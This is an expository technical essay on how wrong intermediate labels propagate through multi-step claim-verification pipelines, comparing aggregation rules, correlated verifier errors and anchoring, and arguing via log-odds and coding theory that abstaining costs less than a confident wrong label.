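# How wrong intermediate labels spread through multi-step verification, and when "don't know" does less damage

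## What a multi-step verification pipeline is

A multi-step verification pipeline splits an input into parts, checks each part, and combines the results into a final verdict. Fact-checking software uses this design on news claims and social media posts. AI developers use it to count factual errors in language models' answers, and related systems apply it to the steps of a mathematical or logical argument. For example, no single web page is likely to settle the claim that James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* were both born in Canada, but a system can look up Cameron's birthplace, find out who directed the film, look up that person's birthplace, and combine the answers.

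The stages run in sequence, so a wrong label on one part can lead to a wrong verdict on the whole. A verifier that cannot settle a part can guess or leave it undecided. Which does less damage depends a good deal on how the pipeline is built.

### The four stages

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, divide the process into decomposition, retrieval, verification and aggregation.

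In decomposition, a language model rewrites the input as a list of sub-claims, each a single checkable statement. The wording of the model's instructions can change the list substantially. Hu and colleagues gave the same paragraph about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, to two popular decomposition methods. One produced eight sub-claims, some too vague to check alone ("Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military"). The other produced five and omitted everything the paragraph said about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

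Retrieval gathers evidence for each sub-claim. In the same experiments, it returned the top three Wikipedia articles or the top ten Google results, depending on the dataset.

A sub-task verifier then compares each sub-claim with its evidence and produces an intermediate label, such as "supported" or "refuted". Researchers usually treat this as natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the evidence) entails another (the sub-claim). Some verifiers output a score between 0 and 1 instead of a word.

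Finally, an aggregation rule turns the labels or scores into one verdict. Hu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the scores and accept the input if the mean exceeds 0.5. Other systems vote, average, apply a logical "and", or pass the whole list to another language model.

Sometimes one part depends on another. In the *Interstellar* example, the system has to find the director's name before it can check where that person was born. If it gets the name wrong, the next step will check the wrong person's birthplace.

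### Where the design came from

Two papers from May 2023 shaped much of what followed. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to grade biographies written by language models, and found that whole sentences were too coarse a unit: 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that convey one piece of information, an idea close to the "summarization content units" that researchers had used since 2004 to grade summaries. If a response *y* contains the set of atomic facts *A*, its score is the share of them that a chosen knowledge source *C* supports:

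score(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*)

Human annotators who checked the facts against Wikipedia gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The score rests on three stated assumptions: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but breaking news does not.

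In *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023) had a language model write a short program for each claim. The program for the Canada example verifies Cameron's birthplace, finds who directed *Interstellar*, uses the answer in a second verification, and ends with the instruction to predict "fact_1 and fact_2". Separate models carry out the individual steps.

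The approach has since become routine. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI measured factual errors on open-ended questions by having its o3 model list the factual claims in each response, then check them in batches of ten with a browsing tool and mark each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI also tested a related grader, used on prompts typical of real ChatGPT traffic, and found that its judgements matched those of humans on 75% of the extracted claims. OpenAI staff who reviewed the disagreements concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. A smaller example is *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a fact-checking competition, which splits a claim into at most two sub-claims and averages their scores with that of the original.

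### Why people use it, and what it costs

Multi-step pipelines are appealing partly because simple questions are easier than compound ones. Pan and colleagues compared their system with the same underlying model judging each claim in a single step, and gave both the correct evidence. On claims that needed two linked pieces of evidence, the multi-step system scored slightly higher, with 75.7 against 73.7 on a 100-point measure (macro-F1, defined below). On claims that needed four, it scored 66.8 against 58.1.

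The other attraction is that someone can inspect the intermediate labels to see where a verdict went wrong, which isn't possible with a single end-to-end verdict. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) gives this as the reason the method is so widely used. Pan and colleagues asked annotators to examine 300 wrong verdicts. Among the two-step claims, 71% of the failures came from a later model badly executing a correct program, while among the four-step claims, 77% came from a faulty program.

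The extra steps require more computation (four to five times the running time, in that system) and create more opportunities for error. Hu and colleagues tested a weak and a strong verifier on claims from Wikipedia, with and without splitting each claim into about four atomic facts. Splitting raised the weak verifier's balanced accuracy (also defined below) slightly, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered the strong one's from 80.0% to 71.1%. Their explanation is that each sub-claim is easier to judge than the whole, but every additional sub-claim brings another chance of bad evidence or garbled meaning, and a strong verifier gains less from the easier questions.

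### The three labels

An intermediate label usually takes one of three values. The verifier labels a part "supported" if the evidence states or directly implies it, and "refuted" if the evidence contains a positive statement incompatible with it. Any other part is "unverified", which papers also call "not enough information", "insufficient" or "unsure". A verifier abstains when it declines to choose between supported and refuted.

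The boundary between "refuted" and "unverified" causes the most trouble. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a language model write out its encyclopedic knowledge and then checks the result, explicitly tells its verifier to label a claim "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence does not mention it. Evidence that a company began in 1920 refutes the claim that it began in 1850, but a page with no founding date does not. *LLMpedia* warns that without this rule, gaps in the evidence get counted as false claims.

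Some systems use only two labels, which hides the problem. FActScore's "not supported" label covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. When Min and colleagues examined 30 facts with this label from PerplexityAI's output, they put seven in a category that often meant only that Wikipedia lacked an expected detail, such as a film missing from an actress's page.

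Under these definitions, "unverified" also describes a claim in relation to a body of evidence, as Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. A true report can change from unverified to supported within a day if new evidence arrives.

### What "unverified" can mean

At least three different situations produce the same label.

Qiu and colleagues distinguish between having no relevant evidence and having related passages that don't settle the claim, and they show that a verifier can learn to detect the first without the second. They trained a small language model on examples in which a fixed placeholder stood in for missing evidence, and it identified new placeholder examples perfectly. It identified none of the 54 test cases in which human annotators had confirmed that the passages were on topic but insufficient. In those cases, it gave "not enough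 information" an average probability of 1.3% and split the rest between supported and refuted. So a verifier may abstain reliably when a search returns nothing and still be confidently wrong when the search returns related but insufficient passages, which seems to me the more common case in practice.

The evidence may conflict. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims, has a fourth label for this, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", because sources can legitimately disagree. Datasets with three labels have no label for such cases, and systems handle them differently. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) converts "conflicting" to "not enough information" when scoring such datasets. *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores each piece of evidence on four equally weighted criteria: how directly it addresses the claim, how well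 details such as names and dates match, how reliable its channel is and how much factual content it carries. It then compares the totals for and against the claim and always commits to an answer, counting both ties and a final finding of insufficient evidence as refuted. That suits its data, posts on X with user-written corrections, where the practical question is whether a post deserves support. LLMpedia uses the reverse rule, so "refuted" means different things in the two systems.

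A pipeline may also answer "not enough information" when the evidence is sufficient. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving a pipeline small collections of passages that human annotators had selected as relevant. The pipeline answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that had a definite correct answer. For 33 of them, the model had been given the complete evidence. The model itself abstained on 15 of the 33. On the other 18 it gave a definite verdict, which automatic consistency rules then cancelled. In one case, the claim was that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. The model found the passage that contradicts this and reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because the rules found no passage supporting that verdict, they replaced it with "not enough information".

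These situations need different remedies. More searching can help when evidence is absent, but in that test, more elaborate search procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without consistently improving the pipeline's accuracy.

### Measuring a verifier

Suppose a verifier labels 100 sub-claims, with these invented results:

| Correct label | Labelled supported | Labelled refuted | Labelled unverified | Total |
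|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 50 | 2 | 8 | 60 |
| Refuted | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Unverified | 6 | 2 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 64 | 12 | 24 | 100 |

- Precision is the share of a given label's uses that are correct: for "refuted", 8 of 12, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of the parts deserving a label that receive it: for "refuted", 8 of 20, or 0.40.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average, over the labels, of F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall: here 0.62.
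- Balanced accuracy is the average recall over the labels: here 0.61.
- Coverage is the share of cases on which the system commits to supported or refuted: here 76 of 100.
- Selective risk is the error rate among the cases on which it commits: here 18 of 76, or 0.24.

Ordinary accuracy in this example is 70%, higher than the averaged measures because the verifier does well on the most common label. In the AVeriTeC sample that Pavlíček and colleagues used, 66 of 100 claims were refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would have had an accuracy of 66%. Its balanced accuracy would have been 25%, because it would have been right on only one of the four labels. Their pipeline had an accuracy of 65.0% and a balanced accuracy of 57.6%.

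Coverage and selective risk come from the study of selective prediction, in which a system may decline to answer. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard form. A classifier *f* produces an answer for input *x*, and a selector *g* decides whether to give it (*g*(*x*) = 1) or abstain (*g*(*x*) = 0). Coverage is the probability that *g*(*x*) = 1, and selective risk is the expected loss of *f* given that *g*(*x*) = 1. The selector is usually a cut-off on an uncertainty score. A stricter cut-off can lower the selective risk, but the system then answers fewer questions.

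The averaged measures hide a distinction that matters a great deal in a pipeline. Of the 20 sub-claims in the table that the evidence refutes, the verifier missed 12. It labelled eight of them supported, which is false acceptance, and left four undecided. Recall, and therefore balanced accuracy, penalises each of the 12 equally. (The opposite mistake, labelling a true part as refuted, is false rejection; the table has two.)

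### The Germanwings claim

It might seem that once every part has the right label, the verdict follows: the claim is true if all its parts are true. A case from Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, shows why this can fail. Their experiments replace correct labels with predicted ones, using rumours that people posted on Twitter during breaking news. One post, from March 2015, reported the crash of a Germanwings airliner. It breaks into four sub-claims:

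| Sub-claim | Annotators' label |
|---|---|
| A Lufthansa Germanwings Airbus jet has crashed | True |
| The jet was carrying 148 people | False |
| The crash occurred in southern France | True |
| The jet was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf | True |

The evidence for the second line is a news report of 144 passengers and six crew, 150 people in total. The dataset still marks the whole claim as true. Akhter and colleagues explain that the post probably dates from very early in the incident, when confirming the crash mattered more than the exact number on board.

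A logical "and" over these four labels gives "false". FActScore's formula gives 0.75, with the passenger count weighted the same as the crash. To reach "true", a system has to judge that the passenger count is a minor detail. Akhter and colleagues do prompt their combining model to weigh sub-claims by importance.

One could reasonably argue that the dataset is wrong and the post is false as written. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how far to trust an AI agent's work, defines a claim as true exactly when all its sub-claims are true. By that definition, the error about the passengers makes the whole claim false. The definition suits a task like repairing software, where "the bug is gone" and "nothing else broke" must both be true. It suits an early news report less well, because readers do not treat every detail as essential. Another source of mismatch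 is that the verdicts on whole claims came with the original rumour dataset, while annotators labelled the sub-claims separately for the later study, with no requirement that the two agree.

The importance of one part can also count against a claim. Zhang and colleagues discuss a post that linked COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths. The rise may be real, but the post's main point is the causal link, so if the evidence refutes that link, the claim fails even if deaths did rise. *The Warrant Gap* has a category for claims whose elements the evidence covers separately without describing one coherent event. An example would be a claim that a minister resigned and was arrested, when one minister resigned and a different one was arrested.

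A pipeline that joins its labels with "and" would therefore disagree with the dataset on the Germanwings claim even if all its labels were correct. Researchers often test pipelines with oracle labels, which are correct labels supplied by human annotators, to see how well the rest of the system would do if the verifier never erred. Pipelines still fall short of perfect scores in these tests, partly because of cases like this one.

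## How one wrong label changes the final verdict

Verifiers mislabel some parts, but a wrong label on one part doesn't always change the verdict on the whole. How often it does depends on the aggregation rule, the number of parts, and whether one error makes others more likely.

### What each aggregation rule does with a wrong label

The strictest common rule, a logical "and", accepts a claim only if the verifier labels every part as supported. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in its experiments. Under it, one false rejection is enough to reject a true claim, while a false acceptance changes the verdict only if the verifier rejects no other part.

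Suppose a verifier splits a claim into five parts and accepts the claim only if it labels every part true. Each label has a 95% chance of being right, whether the part is true or false, and errors are independent. The verifier accepts a true claim only if all five labels are right, which has a probability of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. It accepts a claim with one false part only if it mislabels that part and gets the other four right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.04. With ten parts, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.03. So this rule rarely accepts a false claim, but it rejects 23% of true claims with five parts and 40% of those with ten.

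The rejections of false claims are less reassuring than they look, because some happen for the wrong reason:

| What happens to a claim with one false part | Five parts | Ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted: the verifier misses the false part and supports the rest | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Rejected: the verifier refutes only the false part | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Rejected: the verifier refutes the false part and at least one true part | 0.18 | 0.35 |
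| Rejected: the verifier misses the false part but refutes a true one | 0.01 | 0.02 |

When a claim has ten parts, 38% of the correct rejections include at least one true part labelled as refuted. The verdict is right in those cases, but anyone who reads the labels to find out what is wrong with the claim will think a true part is false.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same arithmetic for long tasks in which any single error means failure. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of completing the whole task falls below *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a verifier that is 95% accurate on each part, the chance of accepting a true claim drops below half at 14 parts, and for one that is 99% accurate, at 69 parts. Small improvements in accuracy therefore matter a great deal for claims with many parts.

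Some claims need other connectives. *TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which a language model writes a logical formula for each claim using "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the system evaluates the formula on the labels. With "or", the sensitivity is reversed, so one false acceptance is enough to accept a claim whose parts are all false. With "not", a false rejection of the negated part counts in the claim's favour. Whether an uncertain label makes the whole verdict uncertain depends on the formula.

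When that system cannot parse its formula, it falls back on a majority vote over the parts. One label decides a majority vote only if the others are evenly divided. In the five-part example, the vote accepts a true claim 99.9% of the time, but it also accepts a claim with one false part 98.7% of the time, and would do so every time if all the labels were correct. A formatting error can therefore turn a rejection into an acceptance even when the labels stay the same.

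Systems that produce scores rather than words often use the lowest score of any part as the verdict. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) uses the highest score instead, because its scores measure contradiction. Several models score how strongly the evidence contradicts each claim in a summary, the system averages their scores for each claim, and the highest average becomes the summary's score. The paper's stated reason is that accurate claims should not dilute a severe error. The drawback is that one claim wrongly scored as severely contradicted can set the score for the whole summary.

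Hu and colleagues chose the harmonic mean as a compromise because the minimum is sensitive to verifier errors. For *n* scores, it equals *n* divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so low scores weigh heavily. If all the other parts score 1, a single part brings the mean below the 0.5 cut-off only when it scores below 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.17 for five parts and 0.09 for ten. A wrong score of 0.05 therefore causes a rejection in both cases, while a less confident wrong score of 0.3 does not. With the minimum, either score would cause a rejection, regardless of the number of parts.

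The rule for combining checks into a verdict can matter more than the quality of the checks. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested software that looks for fabricated references in scientific papers by searching bibliographic databases. They compared three rules using the same lookups. Flagging a reference when any lookup failed to find it caught 83.5% of the bad references but also flagged 72.9% of the genuine ones. Requiring a majority of lookups to fail caught 41.7% and wrongly flagged 20.1%. Requiring every lookup to fail caught 25.1% and wrongly flagged 4.9%.

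Finally, a language model can read the labels and decide the verdict. In the experiments of Akhter and colleagues, the combining model receives the original claim, the sub-claims, the evidence and the labels, so it can in principle overrule a label that the evidence contradicts, but it can also overrule a correct one. No fixed threshold determines when a single label will decide the verdict. Akhter and colleagues left a systematic comparison with "and" and "or" rules to future work.

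### When one part depends on another

The calculations above assume that the verifier can check each part separately, but often it can't. In the *Interstellar* example, if the system gets the director's name wrong, it searches for the wrong person next, and it may read that person's birthplace correctly.

*HyperProve* (2026) describes a system that feeds each answer into the next search, and gives an example of an error spreading. The correct chain of answers was California, Samuel Brannan, Sacramento, Rio Linda. The system got California right, then accepted Francis J. Banfield, a plausible answer that the evidence did not support. The next search led to New York City, and the last one returned New Jersey. The evidence at the final step was coherent but concerned the wrong place, so checking that step alone would not have exposed the error.

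Early mistakes of this kind seem to be common among failures. *BridgeRAG* (2026), which describes another system for linked questions, includes a manual review of 50 queries for which the system did not find both passages it needed. The most common failure, in 38% of these queries, was identifying the wrong person or thing at the first step.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 967 four-step questions with a known answer at each step. One asks about a political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author, so a model has to identify Bernard Shaw and then Ireland before it can choose the party. To measure how much error wrong earlier answers add overall, the paper tests models once with the correct earlier answers supplied and once with the models' own. When the models answered directly, without writing out their reasoning, the error rate at the fourth step was 33.0% with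 their own earlier answers, 4.7 points higher than with the correct ones. Most of the errors at that step therefore came from its own difficulty. The questions were multiple choice, though, so a model with the wrong country can still pick the right party from four options, whereas an open search gives it no options to pick from.

A wrong early answer can cause more errors when a pipeline treats it as settled. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied AI agents doing office tasks such as finding a customer account, adding a note to it and emailing its owner. They planted a wrong account at the start of 1,280 runs across eight models. Without any safeguard, the agents then took 907 actions on the wrong target. When the software locked in the first answer, the number rose to 2,746. In tasks that ended with a message to the account's owner, the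 lookup returned the owner of the wrong account and gave no sign of a problem.

Having a small, cheap model reread the original instruction before each action cut the wrong actions to 189, but the agents asked far more unnecessary questions (2,056 compared with 743), and the share of tasks completed without error fell slightly, from 29.2% to 25.2%. Whether to lock an early answer depends on how often it is right, because locking also keeps agents from abandoning correct answers. In runs without a planted error, agents that had started with the right target later switched to a wrong one in 18% of tasks, and the lock prevented all of these switches.

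### Errors that several parts share

Even parts that don't depend on one another can be mislabeled for the same reason. A pipeline usually has one model check every part, often against the same few pages, so a single bad page can produce several wrong labels.

Assuming that a verifier's errors are independent can make estimates too pessimistic about true claims and far too optimistic about claims with several false parts. If each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, an "and" rule accepts a five-part claim with three false parts about once in 9,000 times (0.05³ × 0.95²). But if, 5% of the time, the search returns a fabricated article that repeats the whole claim, and the verifier supports everything in it, the system accepts the claim one time in 20. A true five-part claim survives 77% of the time when errors are independent, but 95% of the time when the labels are always all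 right or all wrong together, because the same number of errors falls on fewer claims.

*FinVeriQA* (2026), a study of a system that answers questions about company filings, tested what happens when the retrieved page is wrong. The key figure in each passage was replaced with a plausible wrong one, such as 1.27 times the true value, and a small language model answered the same question five times. The most common answer was never right, yet on average 59% of the samples agreed on it, so their agreement showed only that they shared a source. A follow-up check, which passed an answer if its figure appeared in the retrieved passage, caught only 35% of the errors because the passage itself was wrong.

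Where the errors come from the model rather than the evidence, an obvious remedy is to have several different models label each part and take a majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this helps on natural language inference, the task that most sub-claim verifiers perform. The panel had nine models from seven developers, and the test used 1,000 items that 100 people each had labelled. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with a standard formula from survey statistics:

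effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and the roughly 94% that Kohli's simulation predicted for independent voters. Some of these errors are debatable, because the items come from a collection built to study human disagreement and the label counted as correct is the one most people chose. But the panel also fell short of the prediction on two other datasets, by 14 and 8 points.

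Other studies suggest that models share errors on other tasks too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest dataset covers 349 models, found that more accurate models tend to agree more when both are wrong. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. Replacing a weak verifier with several strong ones may therefore add less independence than it appears to.

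*A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulates five repeated checks, varying how dependent their errors are while holding the error rate of a single check at 35%. When the errors were independent, a majority vote raised balanced accuracy from 66% to 77%. The gain shrank as the errors became more dependent, and when they were most dependent, the vote did slightly worse than one check.

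### Drift towards an earlier answer

A model that sees an earlier answer may also shift its own answer towards it, even when its own evidence supports a different one. Psychologists call the equivalent tendency in people anchoring.

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had chains of three models judge whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese officials. Every model received the same official evidence, and the second and third also received the previous model's position and reasoning. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the previous model's position differed from the one the receiving model reached on the evidence alone. The receiving model changed the inherited position in only 42% of those cases, and on average it moved 24% of the way from that position back to its own.

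The researchers showed the first model a slanted set of social media comments, and the resulting shift was 54% smaller by the third model. On a scale from −1 to +1, the later models drifted by 0.097 when they received both the position and the reasoning, but by only 0.021 when they received the position alone. A pipeline that passes on bare labels may thus spread less influence than one that passes on explanations. The questions were political and had no agreed right answer, so the experiment measures influence rather than error.

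In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) asked one leading model questions with known answers and gave it an incorrect claim from an upstream source. When the model saw the claim first and had limited means of checking it, it adopted the claim in 54.2% of its answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before seeing the claim, it adopted the claim in 31.6%. With full ability to check, it adopted the claim in 4.2%, even when the claim came first. Liu presents these results as exploratory because a planned check on the model's tool use failed, and the prompts for the two orderings also differed in length.

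A model's own past errors can have a similar effect. Sinha and colleagues gave models a simple long task in which they looked up a number for each word and kept a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but by turn 15 even the best model in that test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models handled long tasks better, but the planted errors still reduced their accuracy.

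Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the models that did not reason first. A follow-up study, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserted blocks of text into a similar task. The inserted text harmed a counter that the model carried from step to step much more than it harmed the model's handling of individual items.

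The simplest precaution in a verification pipeline is to check each part in a fresh context without earlier labels. This works when the parts are independent, but in a chain, each step has to pass at least its answer to the next.

### What splitting does in working pipelines

In a working pipeline all these effects operate at once, along with errors in the splitting itself. Hu and colleagues offer a formula for the overall trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be the verifier's accuracy on an input of complexity *k*, where the original claim has complexity *k*ₒ and its sub-claims have a lower average complexity *k*_d. Let *e*ᵣ be the chance that a single retrieval misleads the verifier, *E*ᵣ the accumulated retrieval noise over all the sub-claims, and *E*_d the noise from splitting. Then:

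accuracy without splitting = *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*ᵣ)

accuracy with splitting = *A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*_d) × (1 − *E*ᵣ) = *A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*)

Splitting helps when the second quantity is larger. An example with invented numbers shows why a weak verifier has more to gain. Suppose *e*ᵣ is 5% and a weak verifier is 60% accurate on whole claims and 80% on sub-claims. Splitting then helps as long as the combined noise *E* stays below 29%. For a strong verifier, with accuracies of 85% and 90%, the limit is 10%.

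The experiments compared three splitting methods, using verifiers that score how well the evidence supports a statement. These are some of the balanced accuracies, in per cent:

| Inputs and verifier | Not split | VeriScore method | WiCE method | FActScore method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims (WICE), AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims (WICE), MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
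| ChatGPT answers (FELM), MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers (FELM), GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, two of the three methods helped the weak verifier, AlignScore, but all three hurt the strong one, MiniCheck. On the ChatGPT answers, which are about twice as long, two methods helped MiniCheck, so the verifier's strength doesn't fully explain the results. Hu and colleagues tested the effect of length by varying it. When they added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim, MiniCheck's accuracy on the unsplit text fell to 55.5%, and all three methods helped, but by at most a point. When they cut the ChatGPT answers into short claims, all three methods lowered accuracy.

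The FActScore method split long responses from Bing Chat into 58 sub-claims on average. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, splitting reduced the share of correct responses that the pipeline accepted from 84% to 17%. We would expect such a drop from the earlier arithmetic, even with the more lenient harmonic mean. With MiniCheck, the share rose from 23% to 87%, probably because MiniCheck seldom finds a single document that supports a whole long response. Its balanced accuracy hardly changed, because it also accepted many more false responses.

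Hu and colleagues also examined cases in which the pipeline was right without splitting and wrong with it, and identified four kinds of splitting error:

- Omission of context. A claim that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine became "Other countries have proved something", plus two background facts. All of these can be true when the claim is false.
- Ambiguity. A sentence about the discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium produced "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", which does not say which bacterium.
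- Over-decomposition. One method split a statement that three continents surround the Arctic Ocean into three statements, each of which suggests that one continent surrounds it alone.
- Alteration of meaning. A false claim that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank became a list of statements that they did *not* found it.

The last example is the most troubling because the pipeline accepts a false claim even when the verifier labels every sub-claim correctly. The FActScore method tended to over-split, while VeriScore, which keeps only statements it classifies as checkable, tended to omit context. Asking a language model to find and fix these errors raised balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0% for the FActScore method, but only from 67.3% to 68.3% for VeriScore.

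The researchers tested how many sub-claims are too many by building 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from the Bing Chat data and having GPT-4o split each into an exact number of sub-claims. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine sub-claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 to a peak of 0.73 at six sub-claims, then fell back to 0.62 at nine. At every length, the best number of sub-claims was no greater than the number of sentences. Comparisons between lengths are less reliable because longer texts are more likely to contain a false sentence. This changes the mix of correct verdicts, which affects the F1 score.

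These results fit the formula, but they don't confirm it in detail. Hu and colleagues say they never measured the retrieval noise or the splitting noise directly, so nobody can tell how much of a given loss came from bad evidence and how much from bad sub-claims. The formula also multiplies by the verifier's accuracy only once, however many sub-claims there are, so any build-up of the verifier's own errors, as in 0.95⁵, has to be included in *E*.

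Lu and colleagues addressed the same problem by matching how finely a claim is split to the verifier. They measured the information in a sub-claim as the base-2 logarithm of its number of facts, so one fact scores 0 and four facts score 2. Different verifiers were most confident at different levels. With retrieved evidence, a version of Llama 3 did best on single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking did best on groups of four. The researchers then trained a small program to decide, step by step, whether to split a sub-claim again, rewarding it when the verifier became more confident.

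On claims from PerplexityAI that contained two or four facts, this improved accuracy by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. On claims from ChatGPT, confidence rose, but Lu and colleagues describe the accuracy gains as negligible. Their figures for the four-fact ChatGPT claims show lower accuracy than all four competing methods in every setting. With retrieved evidence, for example, accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for the other methods. In the other settings, several of the competing methods had exactly the same accuracy, 0.835, which suggests that they were rejecting nearly every claim under the strict "and" rule and scoring well because most of the claims were false.

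## Why a wrong label costs more than a missing one, and when it does not

Akhter and colleagues conclude from their experiments that cautious abstention passes less error on to the verdict than a confident wrong label does. The same conclusion follows from a general argument with four premises:

1. The next stage treats each label as evidence of a certain strength.
2. It treats an abstention as no evidence either way.
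3. Other labels carry overlapping information, so they can make up for a gap.
4. Nothing later in the pipeline catches a wrong label.

When all four conditions hold, a wrong label does about twice as much damage as a missing one. In pipelines in actual use, any of the four can fail.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose three verifiers each read a different news report and label the same sub-claim. The combiner (whatever applies the aggregation rule) treats each label as 90% reliable and starts from even odds.

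Evidence is convenient to measure in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has ln 9 ≈ 2.2, and 10% has −2.2. The log-odds of independent pieces of evidence add, so each "supported" label adds 2.2 and each "refuted" label subtracts 2.2. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts that Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that adding log-odds is the best possible rule when the labels are independent and their reliabilities are known. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) applies the rule to human voters and counts an abstention as zero.

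| The three labels | Log-odds of the correct answer | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three right | 6.6 | 0.999 |
| Two right, one missing | 4.4 | 0.988 |
| Two right, one wrong | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| One right, two missing | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| One right, one wrong, one missing | 0 | 0.50 |

A missing label takes away 2.2 of support. A wrong label takes away the same support and adds 2.2 to the other side, so it does as much harm as two missing labels.

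### Errors and erasures in coding theory

Engineers who design error-correcting codes arrived at the same ratio. A code adds redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Its minimum distance, *d*, is the smallest number of positions in which two valid messages differ. An "error" is a symbol that changed without any sign of it, while an "erasure" is a symbol that the receiver knows is lost. A code can repair any combination of *e* errors and *s* erasures as long as

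2*e* + *s* < *d*

Guruswami and Huynh-Ngoc (2006), in *Decoding Algorithms for Justesen Code*, give a short proof for Reed–Solomon codes, a widely used family. Deleting the *s* erased positions leaves a shorter code with minimum distance *d* − *s*. After *e* errors, the received message differs from the true one in *e* positions and from any other valid message in at least *d* − *s* − *e*. The true message is therefore the closest if 2*e* < *d* − *s*, and the receiver can use it to fill in the erased symbols.

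The three labels above are the simplest code of this kind, one bit sent three times, with *d* = 3. With *e* wrong labels and *s* missing ones, the log-odds of the correct answer are (3 − 2*e* − *s*) × 2.2, which is positive exactly when 2*e* + *s* < 3. The two results are therefore the same for equally reliable, independent labels on one question.

The two-to-one ratio doesn't hold for every decoder, though. Senger, Sidorenko and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Thresholds for GMD Decoding with (L+1)/L-extended Bounded Distance Decoders*, study decoders for which an error does as much damage as (ℓ + 1)/ℓ erasures, where ℓ is a whole number. The ratio is 2 for an ordinary decoder, which has ℓ = 1, but only 1.33 at ℓ = 3. One such decoder works on several interleaved messages together, which makes the damaged positions easier to find. An erasure does less damage than an error because its position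 is already known, so the difference between them shrinks as the next stage gets better at locating errors.

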